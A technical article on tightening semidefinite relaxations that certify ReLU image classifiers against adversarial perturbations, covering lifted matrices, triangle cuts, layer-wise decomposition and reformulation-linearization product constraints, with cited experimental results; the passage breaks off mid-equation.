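# Redundant product constraints and cutting planes for tightening semidefinite certificates of ReLU networks

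## The certificate and where its looseness comes from

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a set, not only on test samples. The standard problem concerns image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Attack algorithms search for adversarial examples, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist, because a stronger attack may succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of the original image.

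Exact methods always determine whether the property holds, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods enlarge the set of possible network runs to a convex set, where optimization is easy, and try to prove the property there. A property that holds on the larger set also holds for the network. However, a property can hold for the network and fail on the larger set, so enlarging the set too much leaves many robust images without a certificate. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tradeoff between scale and tightness. Verifiers that propagate linear bounds scale to massive models but can be surprisingly loose when the coupling between neurons matters. Semidefinite programs, which optimize a linear function over matrices with no negative eigenvalue, capture that coupling, but their cubic complexity confines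 them to small models. Cutting planes and redundant product constraints are extra conditions that a user adds to such a program to bring its bound closer to the true value.

### The question as an optimization problem

A ReLU network passes an input vector $x_0$ through $L$ hidden layers. Each layer computes its pre-activations, $z_{i+1} = W_i x_i + b_i$, from a weight matrix $W_i$ and a bias vector $b_i$. It then applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, to each entry to get the activations $x_{i+1}$. The output $W_L x_L + b_L$ holds one score per label, and the network assigns the label with the highest score.

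Fix an image $\bar x$ that the network classifies correctly, and a radius $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ ball around $\bar x$ contains every input that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. Now pick one rival label and subtract its score from the score of the correct label. The difference is a linear function of the last hidden layer, $c^\top x_L + c_0$, and the worst case over the ball is

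$$\gamma^* = \min\; c^\top x_L + c_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i x_i + b_i),\;\; \|x_0 - \bar x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

If $\gamma^*$ is positive for every rival label, the network is robust at $\bar x$. The ReLU equations make the problem nonconvex and hard in general. A relaxation replaces them with weaker convex constraints and gives a lower bound $\gamma \le \gamma^*$. The difference $\gamma^* - \gamma$ is the relaxation gap. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues) explains that a positive $\gamma$ proves robustness, while $\gamma^* > 0 \ge \gamma$ leaves the query undecided even though the network is robust.

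### Lifting the network into a matrix

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, started from the observation that three simple conditions define a ReLU. The equation $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ holds exactly when

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x(x - z) = 0 .$$

The product forces $x$ to equal either $0$ or $z$, and the two inequalities select the larger. Bounds have a quadratic form too. A number $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ exactly when $(x-l)(x-u) \le 0$, that is, when

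$$x^2 - (l+u)x + lu \le 0 .$$

For the input layer, $l$ and $u$ are $\bar x - \epsilon$ and $\bar x + \epsilon$. For the hidden layers, interval arithmetic gives them layer by layer with little computation.

Every condition is now linear or quadratic. To remove the quadratics, stack everything into one vector $v = (1, x_0, x_1, \dots, x_L)$ and form the lifted matrix $P = vv^\top$, whose entries are all the pairwise products of $1$, the inputs and the activations. Write $P[x_i]$ for the entries that stand for $x_i$ itself and $P[x_i x_j^\top]$ for those that stand for products. In these entries every constraint is linear. All the difficulty has moved into the requirement that $P$ really be of the form $vv^\top$, which amounts to three conditions: the corner entry is $1$, $P$ is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalue, written $P \succeq 0$), and $P$ has rank one. The first two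 are convex. Dropping the third gives the basic relaxation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_P\;\; & c^\top P[x_L] + c_0 \\
\text{s.t.}\;\; & P[x_{i+1}] \ge 0, \quad P[x_{i+1}] \ge W_i P[x_i] + b_i, \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P[x_{i+1}x_{i+1}^\top] - W_i P[x_i x_{i+1}^\top]\big) - b_i \odot P[x_{i+1}] = 0, \\
& \mathrm{diag}\big(P[x_i x_i^\top]\big) - (l_i + u_i)\odot P[x_i] + l_i \odot u_i \le 0, \\
& P[1] = 1, \quad P \succeq 0,
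\end{aligned}
$$

for $i = 0, \dots, L-1$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Raghunathan and colleagues maximize the rival's lead and leave out the biases; the form here, with the sign reversed, is the one Batten and colleagues use.) The matrix grows quickly. One test network had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, so $P$ has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. Solving the program took around 25 minutes per image on average on a four-core processor, against about five for a linear program.

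Raghunathan and colleagues ran each method on three networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using the same 1,000 test images and $\epsilon = 0.1$. They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack whose success rate is a lower bound on the true error.

| Share of images | Network trained with a gradient bound | Network trained with a linear relaxation | Network trained against PGD |
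|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack succeeds | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Basic relaxation gives no certificate | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program gives no certificate | 97% | 22% | 100% |

The linear program is nearly useless on networks that were not trained for it, while the basic semidefinite relaxation works on all three networks. A similar gap appears in theory for a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons with random $\pm 1$ weights. The linear bound is at least $\tfrac12 md$, while the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$ with high probability.

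Even so, on the third network, 9% of the images withstand the attack but are not certified. Some of them may still be vulnerable. The average margin left after the attack was 1.2 on uncertified images and 4.5 on certified ones, so many uncertified images are close to the decision boundary, where a stronger attack might succeed.

A cleaner measurement needs the exact optimum, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) computed for small random networks in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, averaging over 100 networks at each depth. They sought an upper bound on the largest output. With one hidden layer, the true maximum averaged 1.07 and the basic relaxation's bound averaged 1.13. With two layers, the averages were 2.04 and 2.74, so the excess rose from about 6% to about 34%. They report no exact values for deeper networks, but the relaxation's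 bound rises to 266.3 at five layers, compared with 3,004.9 for the linear program.

### A certificate is a weighted sum

Every semidefinite program has a dual, and here the dual shows most plainly what an added constraint does. Since $v$ contains the constant $1$, each constraint, linear or quadratic, has the form $v^\top Q_k v \ge 0$ for some symmetric matrix $Q_k$. Write the objective as $v^\top C v$, and let $E$ be the matrix with a single $1$ in its corner. Suppose someone finds a number $\gamma$ and weights $\lambda_k \ge 0$ such that

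$$C - \gamma E - \sum_k \lambda_k Q_k \succeq 0 .$$

Multiply by $v^\top$ on the left and $v$ on the right, for any true run of the network. The result is

$$c^\top x_L + c_0 - \gamma \;\ge\; \sum_k \lambda_k\, v^\top Q_k v \;\ge\; 0,$$

so $\gamma$ is a valid lower bound. Equality constraints may take weights of either sign. Control engineers know this argument as the S-procedure, and Fazlyab and colleagues build their whole framework on it, with one matrix inequality that adds up a term for the input set, a term for the activations and a term for the safety property.

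A single neuron shows the whole mechanism. Let $z$ range over $[-1, 1]$ and let $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The claim that $x \le 1$ has this certificate:

$$1 - x \;=\; \tfrac12(1 - z^2) \;-\; x(x - z) \;+\; \tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12(z-x)^2 .$$

The first term is the input bound with weight $\tfrac12$, and the second is the ReLU equation with weight $-1$. The rest is a sum of squares, which for a quadratic is equivalent to being positive semidefinite. Expanding the identity verifies it.

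The weights need not be optimal, because any feasible weights yield a sound bound. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) use this in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, so their solver can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. Their dual has the same optimal value as the 2018 program.

Adding a valid constraint to the relaxation adds one matrix $Q_{\text{new}}$ to the sum and one weight to choose. Setting that weight to zero recovers the old certificate, so in exact arithmetic the best bound cannot get worse. The bound does not improve if $Q_{\text{new}}$ is already a nonnegative combination of the old matrices plus a positive semidefinite one, because the solver could have produced the same effect without it. Such a constraint is called implied, and it usually only makes the solve slower.

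### Why a redundant constraint can matter

A redundant constraint can tighten the certificate even though the other constraints already force it to hold in the original problem.

If a variable $t$ satisfies $t = 3$, adding the constraint $t^2 = 9$ changes nothing in the original problem. In the lifted problem, $P[t]$ and $P[t^2]$ are separate entries. The first constraint fixes $P[t]$ at 3, but positive semidefiniteness only requires $P[t^2] \ge P[t]^2 = 9$, so $P[t^2]$ could be 9 or 9,000. The squared constraint was redundant because it follows from multiplying $t = 3$ by itself, but the relaxation does not multiply constraints. Adding the squared constraint explicitly fixes $P[t^2]$ at 9.

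*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. Any positive semidefinite $P$ splits into a sum of rank-one pieces $\sum_k v^{(k)} v^{(k)\top}$, and the program can constrain only the sum. A linear equality holds for every piece, scaled by that piece's entry for the constant $1$, if and only if the program contains both the equality and its square.

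Positive semidefiniteness gives $X \succeq xx^\top$, where $X$ is the block of products and $x$ is the vector of values. This bounds squares from below but not from above. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, identify the missing inequality, $X \preceq xx^\top$, as the source of the relaxation gap. This inequality is nonconvex, so a convex program cannot include it directly, but any valid constraint that bounds a product from above recovers a little of it.

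The basic relaxation already contains one family of redundant constraints, the quadratic constraints built from bounds on the hidden activations. These bounds are redundant in the original problem because they follow from the input bounds and the network equations. When Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) left the quadratic constraints out, the certificates became vacuous, with more than 90% of images uncertified. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, instead call these bounds unbeneficial and even harmful. They study whether a deep network's program has a strictly feasible point, which solvers need for numerical stability, while the 2018 result concerns how tight the certificate is. Their depth experiments used up to 16 layers of 20 neurons. For a network a few layers deep, the 2018 result is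 more relevant, and a user who drops the hidden bounds to help the solver should measure the effect on the certificate.

### One neuron, drawn with vectors

Because $P$ is positive semidefinite, its entries are dot products of vectors. Each quantity in the network has a vector, and the constant $1$ has a unit vector $\vec e$. The value of a quantity is its vector's component along $\vec e$, and its lifted square is its vector's squared length. In an actual run of the network, every vector lies on the line through $\vec e$, but the relaxation also allows vectors that point off this line.

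For one neuron the ReLU equation becomes $\vec x \cdot (\vec x - \vec z) = 0$, so $\vec x$ and $\vec x - \vec z$ meet at a right angle. This puts the tip of $\vec x$ on a sphere that has $\vec z$ as a diameter. The highest point of that sphere, measured along $\vec e$, is

$$\frac{P[z] + \sqrt{P[z^2]}}{2} .$$

Let $z$ range over $[-1, 1]$ again and suppose the mean input $P[z]$ is $0$. The input constraint allows $P[z^2] = 1$, and then the lifted output can be as large as $0.5$, although $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. A shorter $\vec z$ would give a smaller sphere and a smaller error, so Raghunathan and colleagues recommend constraints that keep the lifted squares small.

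Not every such false value does damage. With rows and columns in the order $1, z, x$, the offending matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\end{pmatrix} .$$

It is an even mixture of two true runs, one with $z = 1$ and one with $z = -1$. No valid linear constraint on $P$ can remove a mixture of true runs, since each run satisfies the constraint and so does their average. The mixture doesn't need to be removed, because a linear objective takes its worst value over mixtures at one of the true runs. The certificate above did prove the correct bound, $x \le 1$.

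Change the input interval to $[-4, 0]$ and real harm appears. The neuron is now always off and its output is always $0$. The input constraint reads $P[z^2] \le -4P[z]$, which permits $P[z] = -1$ and $P[z^2] = 4$. The formula then gives a lifted output of $(-1 + 2)/2 = 0.5$. No mixture of true runs has a positive output, so this solution is simply false, and the gap for the task of bounding $x$ from above is $0.5$. The best certificate that the basic constraints allow is

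$$\tfrac12 - x \;=\; \tfrac18(-4z - z^2) \;-\; \tfrac12 x(x - z) \;+\; \tfrac18(2 + z - 2x)^2 .$$

In the order $1, z, x$, the rank-one pieces of the false solution are $(1, -1, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, \sqrt3, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first misses the ReLU equation by $+0.75$ and the second by $-0.75$, but the solution is still feasible because the program constrains only the total, which is zero. Adding the valid constraint $x \le 0$ closes this gap. This constraint is a special case of the triangle cut, the upper line of the tightest convex region around a ReLU. Batten and colleagues later added the triangle cut to the relaxation, along with a way of splitting $P$ into smaller matrices by layers.

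### When the relaxation is exact

Zhang (2020) proved theorems based on the vector picture in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. Zhang calls the relaxation tight when it has a unique solution and that solution has rank one, which happens exactly when all the vectors are collinear with $\vec e$. This is stricter than requiring a zero gap, because a mixture of two equally bad runs has rank two and still gives the right bound.

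The theorems concern a variant of the verification problem. The network must land within a radius $\rho$ of a chosen target output $t$, and the task is to find the input closest to $\bar x$, in ordinary Euclidean distance, that achieves this. For one hidden layer, $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx_0)$, Zhang proves tightness in two cases. In the first, $\bar x$ already lands within $\rho$ of the target, and the answer is trivially zero. The second requires

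$$\rho < \frac{t_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)} \quad\text{and}\quad \|W\bar x - t\|_\infty < \frac{t_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty ,$$

where $t_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. Roughly, the radius must be small and the target comfortably positive. In between lies a band of bad radii. For a single neuron Zhang finds the band exactly: with target $1$ and $\bar x = -1$, the relaxation is loose when $0.5 \le \rho < 1$.

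For networks with several layers, the only theorem covers the trivial case. Zhang offers an explanation for what happens beyond it, using the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. The second ReLU doesn't change the true problem, but in the relaxation it changes the constraint on the first activation from a ball around the target to a hyperboloid. The shortest vector in the ball points along $\vec e$, and any tilted vector there is clearly longer. On the hyperboloid, a tilted vector can be almost as short, so the optimum usually does not lie along $\vec e$. Zhang's experiments on a convolutional network for MNIST are consistent with this: solutions were rank-one in 100% of cases with one layer and in none with two or more.

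Later papers summarize this result in apparently conflicting ways. Ma and Sojoudi cite Zhang for the statement that these relaxations "are not tight even for single-layer instances". Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, report that the relaxation of a variant problem is exact over one hidden layer under mild assumptions and loose over several. Zhang's text supports Lan and colleagues, who limit the claim of exactness to the variant problem. Ma and Sojoudi's sentence is wrong as an account of the one-layer theorem, but it is defensible for the ordinary attack problem, where the output need only cross a decision boundary. Zhang says that the relaxation of that problem is "often loose", and found it loose over a range of radii on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons.

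Neither version implies much about the certificate defined above. Zhang's relaxation measures Euclidean distance and has no bounds $l$ and $u$ on the activations, whereas the certificate uses an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The theorem therefore does not justify skipping the cuts for a one-layer network.

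## Adding the triangle cut and splitting the matrix by layers

The triangle cut adds less computation to the basic relaxation than any other constraint, because it needs only one linear inequality per neuron and no new variables. It comes from linear programming. Ehlers (2017) used it in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* to enclose each ReLU in a small convex region before searching over which neurons are on and which are off.

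### The upper line of the triangle

Suppose that bounds $l < 0 < u$ are known for a neuron's pre-activation $z$. The neuron is unstable: as far as the bounds show, some inputs turn it on and others turn it off. ReLU is a convex function, so between $l$ and $u$ its graph never rises above the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. That line has slope $u/(u-l)$, which gives

$$x \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

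Together with $x \ge 0$ and $x \ge z$, this encloses a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. The triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where the true output is $0$ but the cut allows values up to $-lu/(u-l)$. This height is 0.8 for $l=-4$ and $u=1$, and raising $l$ to $-1$ lowers it to 0.5, so tighter bounds give a tighter cut. Ehlers computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic, then tightens them by minimizing and maximizing each neuron's value over the linear program, and can repeat this step with the new bounds.

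The cut contains no products, so on the lifted matrix it touches only the entries that stand for the activations themselves. With pre-activation bounds $\hat l_{i+1}$ and $\hat u_{i+1}$ for a whole layer, it reads

$$P[x_{i+1}] \le k_i \odot \big(W_iP[x_i] + b_i - \hat l_{i+1}\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat l_{i+1}), \qquad k_i = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat u_{i+1}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat l_{i+1})}{\hat u_{i+1} - \hat l_{i+1}} .$$

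Written this way, the formula covers stable neurons too. It becomes $x \le 0$ for a neuron that is always off and $x \le z$ for one that is always on. (The lifted version that Batten and colleagues print has the index $i$ on the lower bound. Lan and colleagues give $i+1$, which is correct.)

### Where a linear program beats the basic relaxation

The semidefinite program does not already imply the triangle constraint, even though it is much larger. For one neuron with $l=-4$, $u=1$ and only its input bounded, the quadratic bound is $P[z^2] \le 4 - 3P[z]$, so a mean input of $0$ allows $P[z^2] = 4$. By the sphere formula, the lifted output can then reach $(0 + 2)/2 = 1.0$, while the triangle limits it to 0.8.

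This excess can make the semidefinite program's upper bound looser than the linear program's. The true maximum of $x - z/5$ is 0.8, which the network attains at both ends of the interval. The linear program returns exactly 0.8, but the semidefinite program returns 1.025, at $P[z] = -0.75$.

Raghunathan and colleagues knew in 2018 that the linear program is tighter for a single ReLU. The advantage of their semidefinite relaxation appears when several neurons share inputs. In their example, two inputs range over $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and the objective is the sum of the outputs. The true maximum is $2\epsilon$. The linear program gives $3\epsilon$ because it lets both neurons lie on their upper lines at once. The semidefinite program gives $(1+\sqrt2)\epsilon$, about $2.41\epsilon$, because the vectors for $x_1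 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ cannot both be long. Adding the triangle cut does not change this bound, because each output is about $1.21\epsilon$ at the optimum and the cut allows $1.5\epsilon$.

Since neither relaxation dominates the other, the obvious remedy is to use both sets of constraints. Batten and colleagues prove that the combined bound is at least as good as either bound alone. Extra constraints cannot loosen the semidefinite bound. The combined bound is also at least as good as the linear programming bound because the activation values in any feasible $P$ now satisfy every constraint of the linear program and give the same objective value.

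### When the cut is already implied

The single-neuron comparison left out the basic relaxation's quadratic bounds on hidden activations. For some neurons, these bounds have the same effect as the triangle cut.

Take a neuron with one input again, and add the bound $0 \le x \le u$ on its output, which lifts to $P[x^2] \le u P[x]$. Let $q = u(z-l) - (u-l)x$, so that the cut is the statement $q \ge 0$. Expanding both sides verifies the identity

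$$u(u-l)\,q \;=\; q^2 + u^2 (z-l)(u-z) - (u-l)(u+l)\,x(u-x) - 2u(u-l)\,x(x-z).$$

After lifting the right-hand side, the square $q^2$ is nonnegative because $P$ is positive semidefinite, $(z-l)(u-z)$ is nonnegative by the input bound, and the last term vanishes by the ReLU equation. The remaining term, $x(u-x)$, is nonnegative by the output bound, and its coefficient is nonnegative exactly when $u \le -l$. For such a neuron, the relaxation already implies the triangle cut, so adding it only increases solve time. With $l=-4$ and $u=1$, the output bound alone lowers the largest output the relaxation allows at mean input $0$ from 1.0 to 0.8.

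With the interval reversed to $l=-1$ and $u=4$, the triangle still allows an output of 0.8 at mean input $0$ and the relaxation still allows 1.0. The output bound no longer helps, because the false solution has $P[x^2] = 2$ and the bound permits 4. This happens for every unstable neuron with $u > -l$. At $P[z] = 0$ the relaxation allows $\tfrac12\sqrt{-lu}$, which is then always more than the triangle's $-lu/(u-l)$. The triangle cut therefore tightens the relaxation for neurons whose interval extends further above zero than below it. In the extreme case the neuron is always on. With $l=0$ and $u=1$, for example, its output equals its input, yet the relaxation allows an output of about 0.604 at a mean input of 0.5.

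The argument for skipping the cut when $u \le -l$ covers only neurons with one input, because it uses a quadratic bound on $z$ itself. For a neuron with many inputs, the program bounds the square of each input separately. When $l$ and $u$ come from a sharper method than interval arithmetic, those separate bounds need not imply the matching bound on $z^2$, and the cut adds information that the program would not otherwise use. The argument also needs the output bound, which the basic relaxation lacks for the last hidden layer, though Lan and colleagues add it there.

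The output bound must use $0$ and $u$, with the pre-activation bounds clipped at zero. Raghunathan and colleagues omit the clipping from their printed recursion. Implemented as printed, the recursion gives a neuron with $u < 0$ a negative upper bound, although its output is $0$. The program then has no feasible point, which an automatic script could wrongly report as a certificate.

### Stable neurons

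A neuron with $u \le 0$ is inactive: it outputs zero on every input considered. The cut sets $P[x]$ to zero, and the clipped quadratic bound sets $P[x^2]$ to zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row and column, so both can be deleted without changing the optimal value. Batten and colleagues prove a version in which the matrix shrinks from $1 + \sum_i n_i$ rows to $1 + \sum_i \hat n_i$, where $n_i$ counts all neurons in a layer and $\hat n_i$ leaves out the inactive ones. At small radii many neurons are stable, so the reduction can be large.

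Deleting inactive neurons also matters for the solver. Ueda and colleagues point out that a zero on the diagonal makes every feasible $P$ singular, so the program has no strictly feasible points. They warn that preprocessing cannot find every inactive neuron, since finding them all is about as hard as the original problem. However, their proof of singularity concerns a neuron whose stated upper bound is zero, so it does not apply to an inactive neuron whose computed bound is positive.

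Neurons that are always on stay in the matrix, and the triangle cut does not fully enforce $x = z$ for them. Combined with $x \ge z$, the cut gives the equality $P[x] = P[z]$. But by the theorem of Brown and colleagues, a linear equality holds for every rank-one piece of $P$ only if the program also includes its square. Suppose that two always-on neurons both copy an input $z \in [0,1]$, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The true output is always $0$, but the relaxation with triangle cuts allows $0.25$, because the vectors for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can have the same height along $\vec e$ and still point in different directions.

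Adding the lifted form of $(x - z)^2 = 0$ for both neurons removes this false value. The program of Batten and colleagues does not include these constraints. Each one forces an eigenvalue of $P$ to zero, which destroys strict feasibility. Substituting $z$ for $x$ throughout avoids this, but it ties each layer to the one two steps back, which interferes with the decomposition that comes next.

### One matrix for each pair of layers

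Most entries of the lifted matrix matter only for the requirement $P \succeq 0$. The ReLU equations use products within a layer and between neighbouring layers, and nothing else in the program refers to products between more distant layers, such as the product of an input pixel and a neuron in layer three.

Batten and colleagues therefore replace $P$ with a smaller matrix $P_i$ for each pair of adjacent layers, built from the vector $(1, x_i, x_{i+1})$. Each $P_i$ must be positive semidefinite. Neighbouring matrices share a layer, and they must agree on everything they share:

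$$P_i\big[(1, x_{i+1})(1, x_{i+1})^\top\big] = P_{i+1}\big[(1, x_{i+1})(1, x_{i+1})^\top\big].$$

They call the program with these matrices and the triangle cuts LayerSDP.

The surprising part is that the bound stays exactly the same. The reason is a theorem about matrices with missing entries, which Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) review in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*. Draw a graph with an edge for each known entry. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a shortcut between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. For a chordal graph, some choice of the missing entries makes the matrix positive semidefinite if and only if every largest fully known block is positive semidefinite. Their example is

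$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & ? \\ 1 & 0.5 & 1 \\ ? & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both known $2\times2$ blocks are positive semidefinite. Filling the gaps with $0$ does not make the whole matrix positive semidefinite, but filling them with $2$ does. If the three rows represent three consecutive layers, the question marks are the unused products between the first layer and the third. A network's layers form a chain, which has no cycles, so the theorem applies and the solver never has to compute the missing blocks. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) similarly splits DeepSDP, a certificate in the dual, weighted-sum form, and also obtains an equivalent problem.

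How much this saves depends on the shape of the network. The test network 6×100 has 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. (The 6 counts the output layer, as Lan and colleagues explain.) Before any deletion, the single matrix has 1,285 rows, and the split gives one block of 885 rows and four of 201. Because the input layer is so large, the largest block is less than a third smaller than the single matrix. The saving grows with depth, because extra layers of 100 neurons enlarge the single matrix but leave the largest block at 885 rows. The agreement conditions also add 5,150 equalities for each shared layer, or 20,600 in all. Batten and colleagues note this tradeoff and say that a user can merge several layers into one block when the equalities take too much computation.

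No constraint so far multiplies two different pixels, so the matrix can be split more finely, with a separate block for each pixel joined with the constant and the whole first hidden layer. Batten and colleagues passed their program through a routine from SparseCoLO, a package that looks for such splits and balances block size against the number of equalities. This may explain why their speedups were far larger than the layer split alone would give. Lan and colleagues left the routine out and report longer times. Cuts that multiply pairs of pixels would rule out this finer split.

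FastSDP is a faster variant that keeps the agreement conditions on the activations but drops those on their products. For the 6×100 network, this reduces the number of equalities from 20,600 to 400. The bound is still at least as good as the linear program's, but it can be worse than LayerSDP's and is not guaranteed to match even the basic relaxation's. In the vector picture, consecutive blocks must agree on the height of each activation vector, but not on its length or its angles with the others. The first block's information about how neurons vary together is therefore lost at the boundary, and that information was the main reason to use a semidefinite program.

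### What the experiments found

Batten and colleagues tested eight fully connected networks on the first 100 MNIST test images, excluding those that each network misclassified. They computed activation bounds with symbolic interval propagation, which carries bounds forward as linear expressions and usually gives tighter bounds than plain interval arithmetic. The times are those reported by the solver, MOSEK, so they exclude the time spent setting up the semidefinite program.

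The most direct test of the cut used a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and no adversarial training, at radii from 0.01 to 0.05. At radii 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the basic relaxation verified fewer images than the linear program and took longer. The weakness seen in a single neuron therefore also appears in a trained network. LayerSDP had higher verified accuracy than both methods across the range and was about two orders of magnitude faster than the basic relaxation. The layer split alone cannot explain that speedup, because it only reduces the largest block from 913 rows to 849 before any neurons are removed. Batten and colleagues credit the removal of inactive neurons together with the decomposition, but they don't time the two separately.

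The other seven networks came from earlier papers. The first three rows below show the networks that Raghunathan and colleagues used, at radius 0.1. The radius is 0.026 for the networks with 100 neurons per layer and 0.015 for those with 200.

| Network | PGD accuracy | Linear program | Basic relaxation | FastSDP | LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 94% | 65% | 82% (3,974 s) | 72% (81 s) | 91% (160 s) |
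| Trained with a linear relaxation | 80% | 79% | 80% (2,453 s) | same as LayerSDP | 80% (12 s) |
| Trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 35% | 80% (17,726 s) | same as LayerSDP | 84% (3,392 s) |
| 6×100 | 91% | 21% | not reported (2,456 s) | 24% (31 s) | 75% (545 s) |
| 9×100 | 86% | 18% | not reported (2,386 s) | 18% (39 s) | 35% (470 s) |
| 6×200 | 96% | 30% | not reported (16,030 s) | 33% (89 s) | 92% (2,133 s) |
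| 9×200 | 91% | 27% | not reported (19,698 s) | 27% (131 s) | 42% (1,874 s) |

Times are in seconds per image. For the basic relaxation, the times are averages over three images, and the accuracies are those that Raghunathan and colleagues published. FastSDP and LayerSDP are identical on networks with one hidden layer because these networks have no boundary between blocks.

LayerSDP reaches the PGD limit on two networks and comes within four points of it on two more. It is between 4.5 and 200 times as fast as the basic relaxation, with the smallest speedup on 6×100. FastSDP gains little for its runtime on the deeper networks. It verifies at most three points more than the linear program there, and on 9×100 and 9×200 it verifies no more. On the network trained against PGD, FastSDP falls ten points below the basic relaxation.

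LayerSDP still weakens as networks get deeper. From 6×100 to 9×100, its verified accuracy drops from 75% to 35%, while PGD accuracy drops only from 91% to 86%. It also verifies less than purely linear methods on the two deepest networks, 9×100 and 9×200. In earlier work, kPoly, which relaxes several ReLUs jointly, verified 36.9% and 50.6% on these networks respectively, and OptC2V, which tightens each ReLU by considering all its inputs, verified 38.4% and 52.8%. Batten and colleagues suggest adding the cuts from those methods to LayerSDP but did not try it.

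The triangle cut explains at most part of the rise from 82% to 91% on the network trained against PGD, because the 82% result used interval arithmetic and 1,000 images, while the 91% result used sharper bounds and 100 images. Lan and colleagues, who use LayerSDP as the starting point for their product constraints, reran it with interval arithmetic. It certified 80% on each of the three small networks, about the same as the basic relaxation without the cut. The certified share fell from 75% to 60% on 6×100 and from 35% to 22% on 9×100. With crude pre-activation bounds the cut may gain almost nothing, so users who add it should also tighten those bounds.

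## Multiplying bounds and finding which products are already implied

Product constraints directly bound the product entries of the lifted matrix, which account for much of the relaxation's freedom. The triangle cut does not involve these entries. A short script can generate thousands of product constraints from known inequalities, but many would only slow the solver, so the hard part is deciding which ones to leave out.

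### The recipe

The general method is the reformulation-linearization technique, or RLT. Sherali and Liberti (2007), in *Reformulation-Linearization Methods for Global Optimization*, trace it to papers from 1986 onwards by Warren Adams and Hanif Sherali, who began with problems whose variables must equal 0 or 1. Later papers extended it to continuous variables, and a book by Sherali and Adams treats both cases. The reformulation step multiplies known inequalities to get new nonlinear ones. The linearization step replaces each product of variables with a single new variable. For a ReLU network, the new variables already exist as entries of the lifted matrix, and the recipe becomes:

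1. Write every known linear inequality as an expression that is at least zero. An upper bound on $x$ becomes $u - x \ge 0$, and the ReLU condition $x \ge z$ becomes $x - z \ge 0$.
2. Multiply two of these expressions. Both are nonnegative in every true run, so their product is too, and the new constraint is valid.
3. Substitute $W_i x_i + b_i$ for any pre-activations, expand, and replace each product of variables with its matrix entry.
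4. Discard the constraint if the program already implies it.

RLT can also multiply three or more inequalities. For problems with $n$ variables restricted to 0 and 1, it gives a hierarchy of $n$ levels whose last level describes the convex hull of the feasible points exactly. The lifted matrix has no entries for triple products, so here the user multiplies two inequalities at a time.

Multiplying all the bounds on $n$ variables in pairs gives $2n^2 + n$ distinct constraints, or about 1.23 million for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

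### Four inequalities for one product

Let $x$ lie in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Each variable has two bounds, so there are four ways to multiply a bound on $x$ by a bound on $y$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0 \;&\Rightarrow\; P[xy] \ge l_yP[x] + l_xP[y] - l_xl_y,\\
(u_x-x)(u_y-y)\ge0 \;&\Rightarrow\; P[xy] \ge u_yP[x] + u_xP[y] - u_xu_y,\\
(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge0 \;&\Rightarrow\; P[xy] \le u_yP[x] + l_xP[y] - l_xu_y,\\
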